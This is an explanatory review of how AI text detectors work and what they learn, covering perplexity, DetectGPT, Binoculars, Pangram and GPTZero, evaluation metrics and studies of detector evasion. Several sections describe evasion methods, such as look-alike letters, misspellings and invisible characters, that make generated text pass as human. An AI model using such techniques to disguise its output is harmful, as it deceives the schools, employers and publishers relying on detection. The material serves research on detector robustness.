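# What AI text detectors learn: a general difference between human and machine writing, or the surface statistics of generated text

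## How detectors score a text, and what is in dispute

An AI text detector scores how likely it is that a passage was written by a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rather than by a person. Schools, employers and publishers now rely on these scores when making decisions about people, as Smirnov notes in *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026). The detectors discussed here use only the text, not drafts, keystrokes or account records.

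Detectors often score almost perfectly on benchmarks, which are collections of texts of known origin. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, cite one benchmark whose makers reported over 99.9% accuracy on scientific abstracts written entirely by a GPT model. They find this hard to reconcile with the steady improvement of language models over the same years, which should have made detection harder. Researchers dispute what a detector has learned when it scores that well.

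### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token and adds it to the text.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which the text so far is "refund order please" and the vocabulary holds only four possible next tokens. The tokens stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request, and their raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Each token's probability is exp(score / T) divided by the sum of exp(score / T) over all four tokens, where T is the sampling temperature, which the operator sets.

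| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A token's rank is its place in this ordering: "look up order" has rank 1 and "deny" has rank 4. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top ranks, and a high one spreads it out. Operators can also exclude low-ranked tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, the first two options above would get about 0.76 and 0.24, and the others would get 0. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, presents this as a remedy for top-k's rigidity, since the set grows when many continuations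 are plausible and shrinks when few are.

Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to a given model. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually appeared, average the logarithms, and flip the sign:

log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it), where L is the number of tokens.

If a model assigns the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the text's perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Text with low perplexity is predictable to the model.

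The decoder's settings strongly affect a text's perplexity. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, continue passages from the web. Decoders that searched for the most probable continuation repeated the same phrases in loops. Sampling from the full list of probabilities gave incoherent text with a higher perplexity than human writing, while top-k sampling with a small k gave text that was too predictable. Many claims about "machine text" in the older literature therefore describe the output of one decoder. Practice has since changed, and seven of the eight newer models whose settings *MAGA-Bench* (2026) lists ran with top-k switched off, at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.

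### Supervised detectors

A supervised detector learns from texts labelled "human" or "generated". It usually starts from an encoder, a language model that reads a whole passage at once and turns it into a long list of numbers. RoBERTa is a common choice. The developers add a small final layer that combines these numbers into one score between 0 and 1. They then fine-tune the system on the labelled texts, adjusting its internal settings a little at a time so that the score rises on generated text and falls on human text, without specifying which features of the text should count.

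OpenAI built an early detector of this kind for GPT-2, based on RoBERTa, and described it in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version of the model. A much simpler classifier, which used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs, reached 93% on text from top-k sampling with k = 40, but 74% on text from plain sampling at temperature 1. The RoBERTa detector's accuracy also depended on the sampling method. After training on top-k output from the largest GPT-2, it was about 99% accurate on other top-k output, but only about 50% accurate, the same as chance, on an even mix of human text and temperature-1 output. Its accuracy varied much less across sampling methods when it was trained on nucleus samples.

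Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, turned GROVER, a model that writes news articles, into a detector. They placed a special marker at the end of each article and trained a final layer to classify the article as human or machine from the model's internal state at that marker, using 5,000 articles of each kind. GROVER detected articles written by the largest version of GROVER with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors.

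The GROVER paper explains its detector's success by how the decoder samples text. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, every token in a generated article comes from the top 96% of the model's probability. If the model's probabilities matched human habits exactly, a person's article of n tokens would stay inside that range only with probability 0.96ⁿ, which is under 2% for 100 tokens and roughly one in 700 million for 500. The absence of less likely tokens is therefore a strong clue for a detector that can identify the excluded 4%, and GROVER is well placed to do this for a generator almost identical to itself. Text generated without the cut-off was also detectable, because long passages drifted away from normal language. Detection was hardest with p between about 0.94 and 0.98.

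### Zero-shot detectors

A zero-shot detector runs a passage through an existing language model and computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. It is not trained on labelled examples.

The Giant Language model Test Room (GLTR; Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) shows these statistics to a human reader. For each word, it computes the probability and rank that a small GPT-2 model assigns, and the entropy of the prediction, meaning how evenly the model spreads its probability. It colours words from the top 10 green, the top 100 yellow, the top 1,000 red and the rest purple. Words outside the top 100 were about 2.4 times as common in human texts as in generated ones, and 35 students judged texts with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them. However, the test set was small, and its GPT-2 articles were sampled at temperature 0.7 or with top-k at 40, settings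 that favour top-ranked words.

Average probability and rank do not distinguish a predictable topic from a predictable author. Curvature scores instead compare the passage with slightly altered versions of itself. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a second model to make about a hundred rewrites of the passage, replacing short spans until about 15% of the words in each have changed. It then measures how far the log probability falls, on average, from the original to the rewrites. A model's own output tends to sit near a local peak in probability, so almost any rewrite is less probable. Rewrites of a human passage may be more or less probable than the original.

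*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) obtains a similar signal about 340 times faster. It leaves the passage unchanged and samples alternative tokens at each position from a language model's predictions. The score is (log p(passage) − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over those alternatives. Generated passages scored around 3 and human ones around 0.

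Detectors must also score a text without its prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls the difficulty this causes the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer is unsurprising given the request but very surprising without it, so a detector that uses perplexity alone would label it human. The paper's detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log perplexity by its "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising one language model's predictions are to another, closely related model on the same text. A low ratio means the text is less surprising than the model's predictions, which suggests that a machine wrote it. Binoculars labels a text as generated if it scores below 0.901, and GPT-4's capybara paragraph scored 0.73.

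### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten texts, where higher means more likely generated:

| Origin | Scores |
|---|---|
| Generated | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Human | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as generated. Recall is the share of generated texts the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches four of the five generated texts (recall 80%) and flags one of the five human texts (false positive rate 20%). At 0.75, it catches three and flags no human texts.

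AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated text scores above a randomly chosen human one. The generated text scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score human texts higher. Gehrmann and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.87 from the rank colours and 0.71 from average probability. Mitchell and colleagues got 0.95 on news articles by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot score.

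Macro-F1 does depend on the threshold. It is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and precision is the share of texts given a label that were labelled correctly. In the example, macro-F1 is almost the same at a threshold of 0.5 (0.80) as at 0.75 (0.79), although the detector wrongly flags a human writer's text at only one of those thresholds.

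For this reason, Hans and colleagues consider AUROC and F1 inadequate on their own, and report recall at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low requires a great many human texts. In a sample of five, a single false positive already gives a rate of 20%.

### The ideal test and its missing half

Statistics has an answer to what a detector should compute if it could. The best possible test, in the sense that no other catches more generated text at the same false positive rate, uses the likelihood ratio:

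p(text | machine) / p(text | human)

The numerator is the probability that a machine would produce exactly this text, and the denominator is the probability that a person would. Smirnov points out that a score based only on predictability replaces the numerator with the text's probability under some reference model and omits the denominator.

An example with invented numbers shows how a predictability score can mislead. A standard lease clause has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under both the machine and human writers. An anecdote of the same length has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under the machine and 10⁻⁷⁰ under human writers. A predictability score ranks the clause as more machine-like because it is much more probable under the machine. But the ratio of machine to human probability is 1 for the clause, which is no evidence either way, and ten billion for the anecdote, which favours the machine.

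No one can calculate the ratio exactly. The numerator depends on which model wrote the text, the prompt and the settings. The denominator requires a probability model of human writing, and the closest thing to one is a language model trained on human writing, which the detector already uses for the numerator. Curvature scores and Binoculars correct for how predictable the passage should be, and Smirnov treats this as restoring part of the missing denominator. But the correction comes from language models' predictions, so it is at best an indirect estimate of what people write.

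Supervised detectors learn the ratio from labeled examples. With equal numbers of human and generated texts, a perfectly trained classifier would output ratio / (1 + ratio), so in principle the labels supply the denominator that zero-shot scores lack. But they supply it only for the texts in the training set, and the classifier can use any feature that separates the two classes there. Machine learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut when it isn't the property the classifier was meant to learn. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found one in a widely used set of scientific abstracts, where checking for a double space was enough to tell human from generated text with 99% accuracy. That is a dataset artifact, a product of how someone assembled the collection. Other features, such as average word length, belong to the writing itself, and whether they count as shortcuts depends on whether they still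 separate the classes outside the training data.

### Three claims about what detectors learn

One claim is that detectors have learned only what generated text typically looks like. Wolff and Wolff (2020) reached this conclusion in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* after look-alike characters caused a RoBERTa detector to classify most generated texts as human. They wrote that detectors "decide what is characteristic and uncharacteristic of neural text", an older term for generated text. On this typicality view, detectors label everything else human. Smirnov more recently proposed a version of this view in which fine-tuning amplifies a sensitivity to typicality already present in the encoder.

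Others hold that good detectors pick up a general difference between human and machine writing. Bao and colleagues expect one because a language model trained on a huge collection of human text reproduces collective habits and tends to choose statistically likely words, whereas an individual writes from a meaning and an intention, without that tendency. If so, the difference should hold across topics and models. Binoculars provides evidence for this view, since it uses two small Falcon models and no ChatGPT data, yet detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

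The remaining claim is that there is no single difference to learn. OpenAI's 2019 report acknowledged the extreme case, in which models imitate the distribution of human text so well that the content of a passage no longer reveals its source. Hans and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be undetectable by definition, but reply that current models are imperfect. A weaker version of the claim does not depend on perfect models, so this reply does not refute it. "Human" covers lawyers, children and people writing in a second language, and "machine" covers many models under many prompts. A boundary that separates one human group from one model's output may be useless for another pair, or may even label the human text as machine and the machine text as human.

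The three claims are hard to tell apart on the training data, where all of them allow a near-perfect score. Their predictions differ under distribution shift, when the test texts are unlike those the detector learned from. If the typicality view is right, generated text that becomes unusual in any way, even a way in which no person writes, should start to pass as human, and very conventional human prose should be flagged as generated. If the detector has found a general difference, it should keep working on unfamiliar models, and small edits that don't change who wrote the text should hardly move its score. If there is no single difference, results should vary widely across pairings of writers and models, and some AUROCs should fall below 0.5.

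Hans and colleagues fed random sequences of tokens to their own detector, Binoculars, which scored them as confidently human. The sequences averaged about 1.35, while real human writing averages about 1. They had expected this, because a language model would almost never produce such strings. A person would almost never produce them either, but the score doesn't include any measure of how likely a person is to write a text.

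## The view that detectors learn only what is typical of generated text

The typicality view goes back to a short 2020 paper in which Wolff and Wolff altered generated texts and measured how often detectors still caught them. Recall fell sharply, but it is less clear what this implies about detectors in general, partly because they never applied the same changes to human writing.

### The 2020 experiments

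The test set held 5,000 texts generated by the largest GPT-2 with top-k sampling at 40. The main detector was the RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI released for GPT-2, which was trained on 500,000 texts according to *Mutation-Based Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detectors* (2023). It caught 97.44% of the generated texts before they were altered.

Wolff and Wolff then altered the texts in two ways. They swapped letters for homoglyphs, which are characters that look the same but have different computer codes, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". They also replaced correctly spelled words with common misspellings from a list on Wikipedia. People often misspell words, but they would not normally use homoglyphs. Both changes were meant to move the text away from what GPT-2 would write while leaving it almost the same for a reader.

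| Change to the generated texts | Amount changed | Detector's recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 97.44% |
| One consonant ("p") for a look-alike | 1.5% of characters | 42.25% |
| One vowel ("e") for an accented "é" | 1.5% of characters | 18.11% |
| The same vowel for a look-alike | 1.5% of characters | 16.11% |
| Two vowels for look-alikes | 1.5% of characters | 13.57% |
| Two vowels for look-alikes | every occurrence | 0.26% |
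| Common misspellings | 5% of words | 22.68% |

In the tests that changed 1.5% of characters, Wolff and Wolff left out texts with too few of the target letter, but each test still covered at least 2,500 texts. In the test that swapped two vowels, the average probability the detector gave of a text being human rose from 5% for the originals to 82% for the altered versions.

Vowel swaps lowered recall much more than consonant swaps, although the same number of characters changed. Wolff and Wolff noted this but did not explain it. The detector evidently responded to more than the number of strange characters in a text. The "é" is a familiar letter, used in French and in English words such as "café", yet it lowered recall nearly as much as the Cyrillic letter.

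To test whether the effect carried over to other detectors, Wolff and Wolff pasted 20 texts into the online demo of GROVER. It labelled 19 of them as machine-written before the letter swaps and 4 afterwards. Misspellings reduced the count from 19 to 10 on a new set of 20 texts. The samples are small, but a drop from 19 to 4 is far too large for chance. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) summarises a larger test by Gagiano and colleagues, in which look-alike letters flipped the label on 97 of 100 articles that GROVER had firmly labelled as machine-written.

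The test on GLTR is much weaker evidence. GLTR colours words for a human reader and does not classify the text, so Wolff and Wolff compared screenshots of 10 texts before and after each change. GLTR's web page did not accept Cyrillic letters, so they used "é" for the letter swap. The colours moved towards the pattern typical of human writing, but this is a visual impression without an error rate.

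### From the results to the claim

Wolff and Wolff also measured how much the letter swaps had changed the text. They ran the smallest GPT-2 model on 50 texts of each kind and recorded where each token ranked in its predictions.

| Kind of text | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Generated | 14 |
| Human | 128 |
| Generated, with look-alike letters | 371 |

GPT-2's own writing stays close to the small model's best guesses, and people stray further from them. The altered text strayed almost three times as far as human writing. It resembled neither class, since GPT-2 does not scatter Cyrillic letters through English words and people don't either, yet the RoBERTa detector called nearly all of it human. From this, the argument runs as follows:

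1. Text with look-alike letters is not typical of generated text.
2. It is not typical of human writing either.
3. A detector that had learned what both kinds of writing look like would find that the altered text matches neither, and would have no reason to prefer "human".
4. The detector nevertheless chose "human" for 99.74% of the texts in which look-alikes replaced every "a" and "e".
5. The detector has therefore learned a description of generated text only, and gives the label "human" to whatever does not fit it.

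Wolff and Wolff therefore concluded that detectors judge only what is typical of generated text. They expected that something like a spell-checker could handle the look-alike letters, but thought that the kinds of changes people make would be much harder to defend against and would require detectors to model human writing better as well.

### Problems with the inference

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a detector that had learned both classes would have no reason to favor "human". A two-class classifier has no "neither" output. Its final layer produces one number for every text, even one unlike anything in the training data, and that number depends on which side of the boundary the text happens to fall.

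For example, a detector could use only the average ranks above, with a cut-off at 71, halfway between generated text (14) and human text (128). That cut-off depends on both classes. The altered text, at 371, is much further above it than real human writing is, so the detector would classify it as human with great confidence, even though it has no default to "human". The same thing can happen with OpenAI's classifier, which does not compute GPT-2 ranks but also has a boundary. Evidence for a default would have to come from many unrelated kinds of odd text that all fall on the same side, because one kind shows only where that kind falls.

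Even the ideal test, the ratio of machine to human probability, would probably have classified these texts as human. With top-k at 40, GPT-2 will almost never produce an English word containing a Cyrillic letter. People rarely write such words either, but someone who switches between a Russian and an English keyboard will occasionally produce one. Both probabilities are minute, but the human one is probably far larger, so the ratio favours "human". That answer is wrong only because someone edited the text after the model wrote it, and the machine probability in the ratio covers only unedited output. A detector could therefore make the same mistake Wolff and Wolff observed even if it had learned a great deal about human writing.

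The letter swap also changes the detector's input, which consists of code numbers for tokens rather than letter shapes. A common word such as "people" is normally a single token, but it breaks into several rare fragments when one of its letters is replaced by a lookalike with a different code. Dilworth cites a 2024 study of homoglyphs, *SilverSpeak*, which found that changing 10% of the characters altered the tokenization 70% of the time. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) repeated the letter swap on a RoBERTa detector and attributes the effect to these rare tokens, which the detector's learned statistics do not cover.

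If that is right, reversing the swap should restore detection. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, mapped each look-alike back to the letter it imitates before scoring, and a RoBERTa classifier recovered 94% of its normal recall. Smirnov reports a similar recovery with standard character clean-up. So the swap kept the classifier from recognizing the words but did not change what it had learned about them. Broken tokenization does not explain why the garbled input was classified as "human" rather than "generated", so that part of the 2020 result still needs an explanation.

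The misspelling result fits all three claims about what detectors learn, although misspellings look like a better test because they are a normal part of writing. On the typicality view, misspelled words are less predictable, so the text looks less like GPT-2's. Someone who believes in a general difference can reply that people misspell more often than language models do, so a text with 5% of its words misspelled does carry evidence of a human author, even though the misspellings here were added deliberately. The fall in recall from 97% to 23% is still awkward for anyone who claims that the difference is robust. If there is no single difference, the detector has learned a boundary between GPT-2's output and a particular collection of web pages, and misspellings happen to lie on the web pages' side of it.

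The size of the misspelling effect also varies widely between studies. Shill and Nandi found that common misspellings lowered recall only from 23% to 21% for their RoBERTa classifier and from 74% to 72% for Binoculars. But their procedure changed only about 1% of the words, compared with 5% in the 2020 study. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) found that typing errors considerably lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's base and large RoBERTa detectors.

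The precise numbers from 2020 all come from one detector and one generator at one setting. The setting matters because top-k sampling restricts the generator so tightly that an unexpected token is unusually informative. Wolff and Wolff also reported only recall on generated text. They did not test the RoBERTa detector on altered human texts, so their results cannot show whether it treats odd human writing the same way.

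### Whether "human" is the default answer

Shill and Nandi made the missing comparison by applying the same changes to human and generated texts. They ran both through nine detectors, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts. Their main source of texts was *RAID* (2024), a benchmark that took its set of look-alike letters from Wolff and Wolff, so this is a fairly close follow-up to the original experiment. They also inserted invisible, zero-width characters.

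The table shows the percentage of texts that four of the detectors flagged as generated. The RoBERTa classifier was trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions and is not the one from OpenAI. "Log-likelihood" is the average log probability of the tokens under GPT-Neo, a small language model.

| Detector | Generated, unaltered | Generated, look-alike letters | Human, look-alike letters | Generated, invisible characters | Human, invisible characters |
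|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binoculars | 74 | 16 | 0 | 80 | 62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38 | 61 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood | 21 | 11 | 0 | 95 | 98 |

The RoBERTa classifier behaved much as Wolff and Wolff would have expected. It flagged none of the altered texts, human or generated. When Shill and Nandi compared altered generated texts with unaltered human ones, the AUROC was 0.08 for look-alike letters and 0.02 for invisible characters, so the classifier nearly always rated the altered generated text as more human than the real human writing. The imaginary detector above likewise placed the altered text beyond the human average.

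The label that zero-shot detectors default to on altered text varies with the detector and the model behind it. Log-likelihood flagged 98% of human texts with invisible characters as machine-generated, and on a second collection, DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 70% of human texts with look-alike letters when it used GPT-2 for its probabilities, but 1% when it used GPT-Neo. The choice of model mattered even more with invisible characters. The GPT-Neo version flagged 2% of human texts, while the Falcon version, which was the better detector on clean text, flagged 99.9%.

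The flags probably occur because an invisible character repeated throughout a text forms a regular pattern. After a few words, a language model can predict how the pattern continues, which raises the average probability of the text. The text is then predictable to the scoring model even though it looks nothing like what a chatbot writes. Random tokens are unpredictable, and Binoculars scored them as human. If this explanation is right, zero-shot detectors support a revised version of the typicality view, in which the score depends on predictability and not on resemblance to actual generated text. The original version, in which anything uncharacteristic of generated text is scored as human, is wrong for these detectors.

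The evidence on trained detectors is also mixed. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, the share of generated texts that a RoBERTa detector caught fell from 100% to 59% when look-alike characters replaced 20% of the letters, and was still 59% when they replaced 30%. If the detector simply labeled strange text as human, replacing more letters should have made it label more texts as human. Smirnov found that heavy corruption could make detectors flag text as generated again.

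RADAR, another trained detector in Shill and Nandi's test, learned by competing against a paraphrasing program. It flagged none of the texts with invisible characters, but it scored the altered generated texts higher than unaltered human ones in 96% of comparisons. Their scores were generally too high for ordinary human writing but too low for a flag. The verdicts alone would have suggested a human default here as well.

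Even when a trained classifier consistently labels text as human, it may be responding to a specific feature. Extra paragraph breaks are not unusual, yet they cut the RoBERTa classifier's recall from 23% to 1%. The classifier seems more likely to have learned to associate line breaks with human authors than to be reacting to unfamiliar text in general.

Some researchers deliberately design detectors to treat text as human unless it resembles generated text. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that generated text forms a compact group because it comes from a limited family of models, while human writing is too varied for any training set to represent. One of their detectors uses an encoder to turn each text into a point in a high-dimensional space. The encoder is trained to place generated texts near a common centre, and the detector classifies a new text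 as human if it lies far enough from that centre.

Zeng and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns the human texts in the training data. Let D measure how far these texts differ from human writing at large, with 0 meaning no difference. They prove that, when D is large, there is a classifier whose loss on the training distribution is within a small amount Δ of the best possible, but whose loss on real-world text exceeds the best possible by more than 0.9 × q × (D + 1) × Δ, where q is the share of human texts. If half the texts are human and D is 99, the excess on real-world text is more than 45 times Δ. They do not prove that ordinary training will produce such a classifier.

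Replacing a standard two-class final layer with the distance rule raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98 on a collection of texts from 27 language models, and from 0.85 to 0.95 on RAID, which includes paraphrased and misspelled texts. These gains are hard to reconcile with Wolff and Wolff's view. If ordinary detectors already learned only what generated text looks like and called the rest human, making that rule explicit should have helped little. Zeng and colleagues make nearly the opposite diagnosis, that two-class detectors learn the particular human texts in their training data too well and then fail on other people's writing. The comparison is not a clean test of either diagnosis, because the new detectors also used labelled human texts in an additional training step.

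The good scores on RAID also show that a rule of this kind need not be fragile. Altered generated text passes as human only if the encoder maps it far from the centre, and that depends on which differences the encoder captures.

### Later versions of the claim

Dilworth's *Hijacking Text Heritage* contains the most literal recent restatement of this view. Its review of earlier work repeats that detectors judge what is characteristic of generated text, and adds that when a text is atypical of both models and people, classifiers "tend to assign a human label". Dilworth takes this from the 2020 paper and does not test an AI detector. Dilworth's experiment tested whether look-alike letters stop a program from recognising a writer's style. They did once about 37.5% of the words contained one, but the test sentence had eight words, so the threshold was three altered words in a single sentence.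 A program that checks authorship returns "not this author" when nothing matches, which is the one-sided rule that Wolff and Wolff ascribed to detectors. The experiment illustrates the idea in a neighbouring field but does not add new support for it.

*SilverSpeak* (2024) is a broader study, covering seven detectors and five datasets. Replacing letters with look-alikes reduced the correlation between verdicts and true authorship to about zero for every detector, although the share of letters that had to be replaced varied. This confirms that the weakness is not limited to OpenAI's classifier. But the correlation would be zero whether a detector called everything human, called everything generated, or guessed, so the result doesn't show which way the errors went.

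*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that detectors trained and tested on the same collection may learn its stylistic patterns instead of general properties of generated text. This is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether the patterns come from the generated text, the human text or the contrast between them. Smirnov argues more specifically that fine-tuning amplifies an existing sensitivity to predictability, which does not require detectors to classify every kind of odd text as human.

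### What would strengthen or refute it

A useful experiment would train two detectors on the same generated texts but different human ones. The generated texts would come from a base model, sampled with enough randomness to include some spelling mistakes. One detector would get hasty forum posts as its human examples, and the other would get copy-edited news. If detectors learn only what is typical of generated text, both should react to additional misspellings in much the same way. If they learn how the generated texts differ from the human texts in their training data, the detector trained on news should treat misspellings as a sign of a machine, while the one trained on forum posts may treat them as a sign of a person.

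Another useful test would alter both generated and human texts without swapping characters, for example by shuffling sentences, changing topic abruptly or using unusual but correct vocabulary. If detectors with different training data consistently labelled all of these texts "human", that would be much better evidence that detectors default to "human" on odd text than more letter swaps would provide. Verdicts that changed direction with the type of oddity or the training set would count against such a default.

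Altered machine text can test only half of the typicality view. The other half is that detectors flag conventional human prose, and testing it requires unaltered human texts.

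## The view that good detectors learn a real and general difference

The companies that sell detectors deny that their products recognise only what is typical of generated text. Max Spero, a co-founder of the detector company Pangram, says in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human". On this view, OpenAI's classifier failed in 2020 because its training was narrow. It had seen the output of one model, GPT-2, alongside one collection of web pages. A detector trained on many kinds of human writing, each paired with generated text that closely resembles it, should learn little except what separates human authors from machines.

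### How the companies train detectors

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a method that starts with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were common. The documents are varied but unevenly distributed. Product and business reviews make up 15 million and books another 7 million, while student writing, where a false accusation can do the most harm, accounts for 23,000.

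For each human text in the training set, the company has a language model write a counterpart, which Emi and Spero call a synthetic mirror. For an 80-word, three-star restaurant review, the prompt asks for a three-star review of the same restaurant in about 80 words. For an essay, the model first proposes a title and then writes an essay of the same length under that title. Some prompts supply the opening sentences of the human text and ask the model to continue, which makes its style more like the original. The company also adjusts the prompts by hand to remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

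Matching generated reviews to human ones works because a feature that is equally common in both classes is not evidence for either. Suppose human reviews average 80 words, and a chatbot that is simply asked for a review writes 200. A classifier could then do well by counting words. If each generated review is instead matched in length to a human one, counting words is of little use. The same is true of topic and star rating. But matching equalises only the features that someone thought to put in the prompt.

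More data of this kind soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of text, and a million examples in total did not lift it above 98%. Emi and Spero's explanation is that most examples are so easy that the classifier learns nothing further from them. They therefore went looking for difficult ones:

1. Train a first detector on 360,000 texts, half of them human and half mirrors.
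2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect texts that it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 for each type of text.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these.
4. Add the flagged texts and their mirrors to the training set and retrain.
5. Repeat until the detector stops improving.

This procedure, called hard negative mining, removes shortcuts that matching misses. If generated reviews nearly always name the restaurant in the first sentence and the detector learns this, it will also flag people who write that way. Their reviews then enter the training set with the label "human", which makes the feature less informative, and the detector has to rely on other features. However, the 2024 procedure searches only for false positives, so it does not remove shortcuts based on features that make text look human, such as spelling mistakes, which lead the detector to miss generated texts.

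By Pangram's own figures, mining cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents that the company had kept out of training, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. On email, which the company had excluded from training altogether, the rate fell from 6.60% to zero in the report's table, although the report's text gives 0.8% for a collection of Enron emails. Either figure suggests that the detector learned something that carries over from one type of human writing to another. The comparison before and after mining covers only human texts, so part of the gain could come from the detector flagging less text of every kind. It cannot be flagging very little, though, since it still caught over 97% of the texts by each of eight language models at a false positive rate of 1%.

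Pangram's main competitor, GPTZero, describes a similar programme in *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a training collection of about 28.5 million documents, over half of them news. When users dispute verdicts, the company groups the disputed documents to find the types of text on which it needs more data. Before training, staff look for and remove formatting differences between the human and generated halves of each dataset. The detector has a third class, "mixed", for documents that contain both kinds of writing. The company keeps the architecture secret.

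### The companies' own scores

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures cannot all describe one score on one set of texts, because a detector with those two error rates would score the generated text higher in at least about 99.66% of pairs of one human and one generated text, which means an AUROC of at least about 0.9966. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, which quotes the company's model card, the figures come from different collections. The false positive rate comes from a million English web texts, of which the detector flagged about 41, and the miss rate comes from 519,993 texts generated by 26 models.

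Adam and colleagues report that GPTZero caught between 97.4% and 99.7% of generated texts in five categories, including essays, scientific abstracts and product reviews, with a false positive rate below 1% in each. The texts came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, all recent models at the time. Pangram 3.1 caught 87% of the same generated abstracts. In Pangram's 2024 tests, GPTZero did worse than Pangram, missing 10% of generated texts. Each company comes first in its own comparison, so the rankings are weak evidence of which detector is better. Both companies find that accuracy can be well over 90% on ordinary chatbot output, and outside tests support this.

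### An outside test

The most detailed of these tests is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), by two University of Chicago economists who declare no conflict of interest. They collected 1,992 human passages of six types, all from before 2020, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length. They then scored all the passages with Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

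In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the false positive rate, and the second is the share of generated texts the detector missed from whichever of the four models it did worst on.

| Type of text | Average words (human) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.4 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 7.0 | 2.2 / 4.5 |
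| Blogs | 199 | 0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0 / 2.1 |
| News | 460 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 1.0 |
| Résumés | 790 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 |
| Novels | 967 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 |

These are best-case numbers because, for each detector and type of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best on the passages they were testing. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, a change no user would know to make. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of each model's texts. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages and missed at most 2.9%. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% but missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

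At the same threshold, the RoBERTa classifier flagged 95% of the human passages and at least 98% of the generated ones, so it no longer usefully separated the two classes. Its tendency to label text as machine-written is the opposite of the "human" default that Wolff and Wolff described.

Accuracy fell on passages under 50 words. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% on short restaurant reviews, and it missed 22% of the news snippets by Claude Opus 4, probably two texts out of nine. GPTZero missed 44% of the same snippets. Originality.ai did not score some texts of this length, so Jabarian and Imas left it out.

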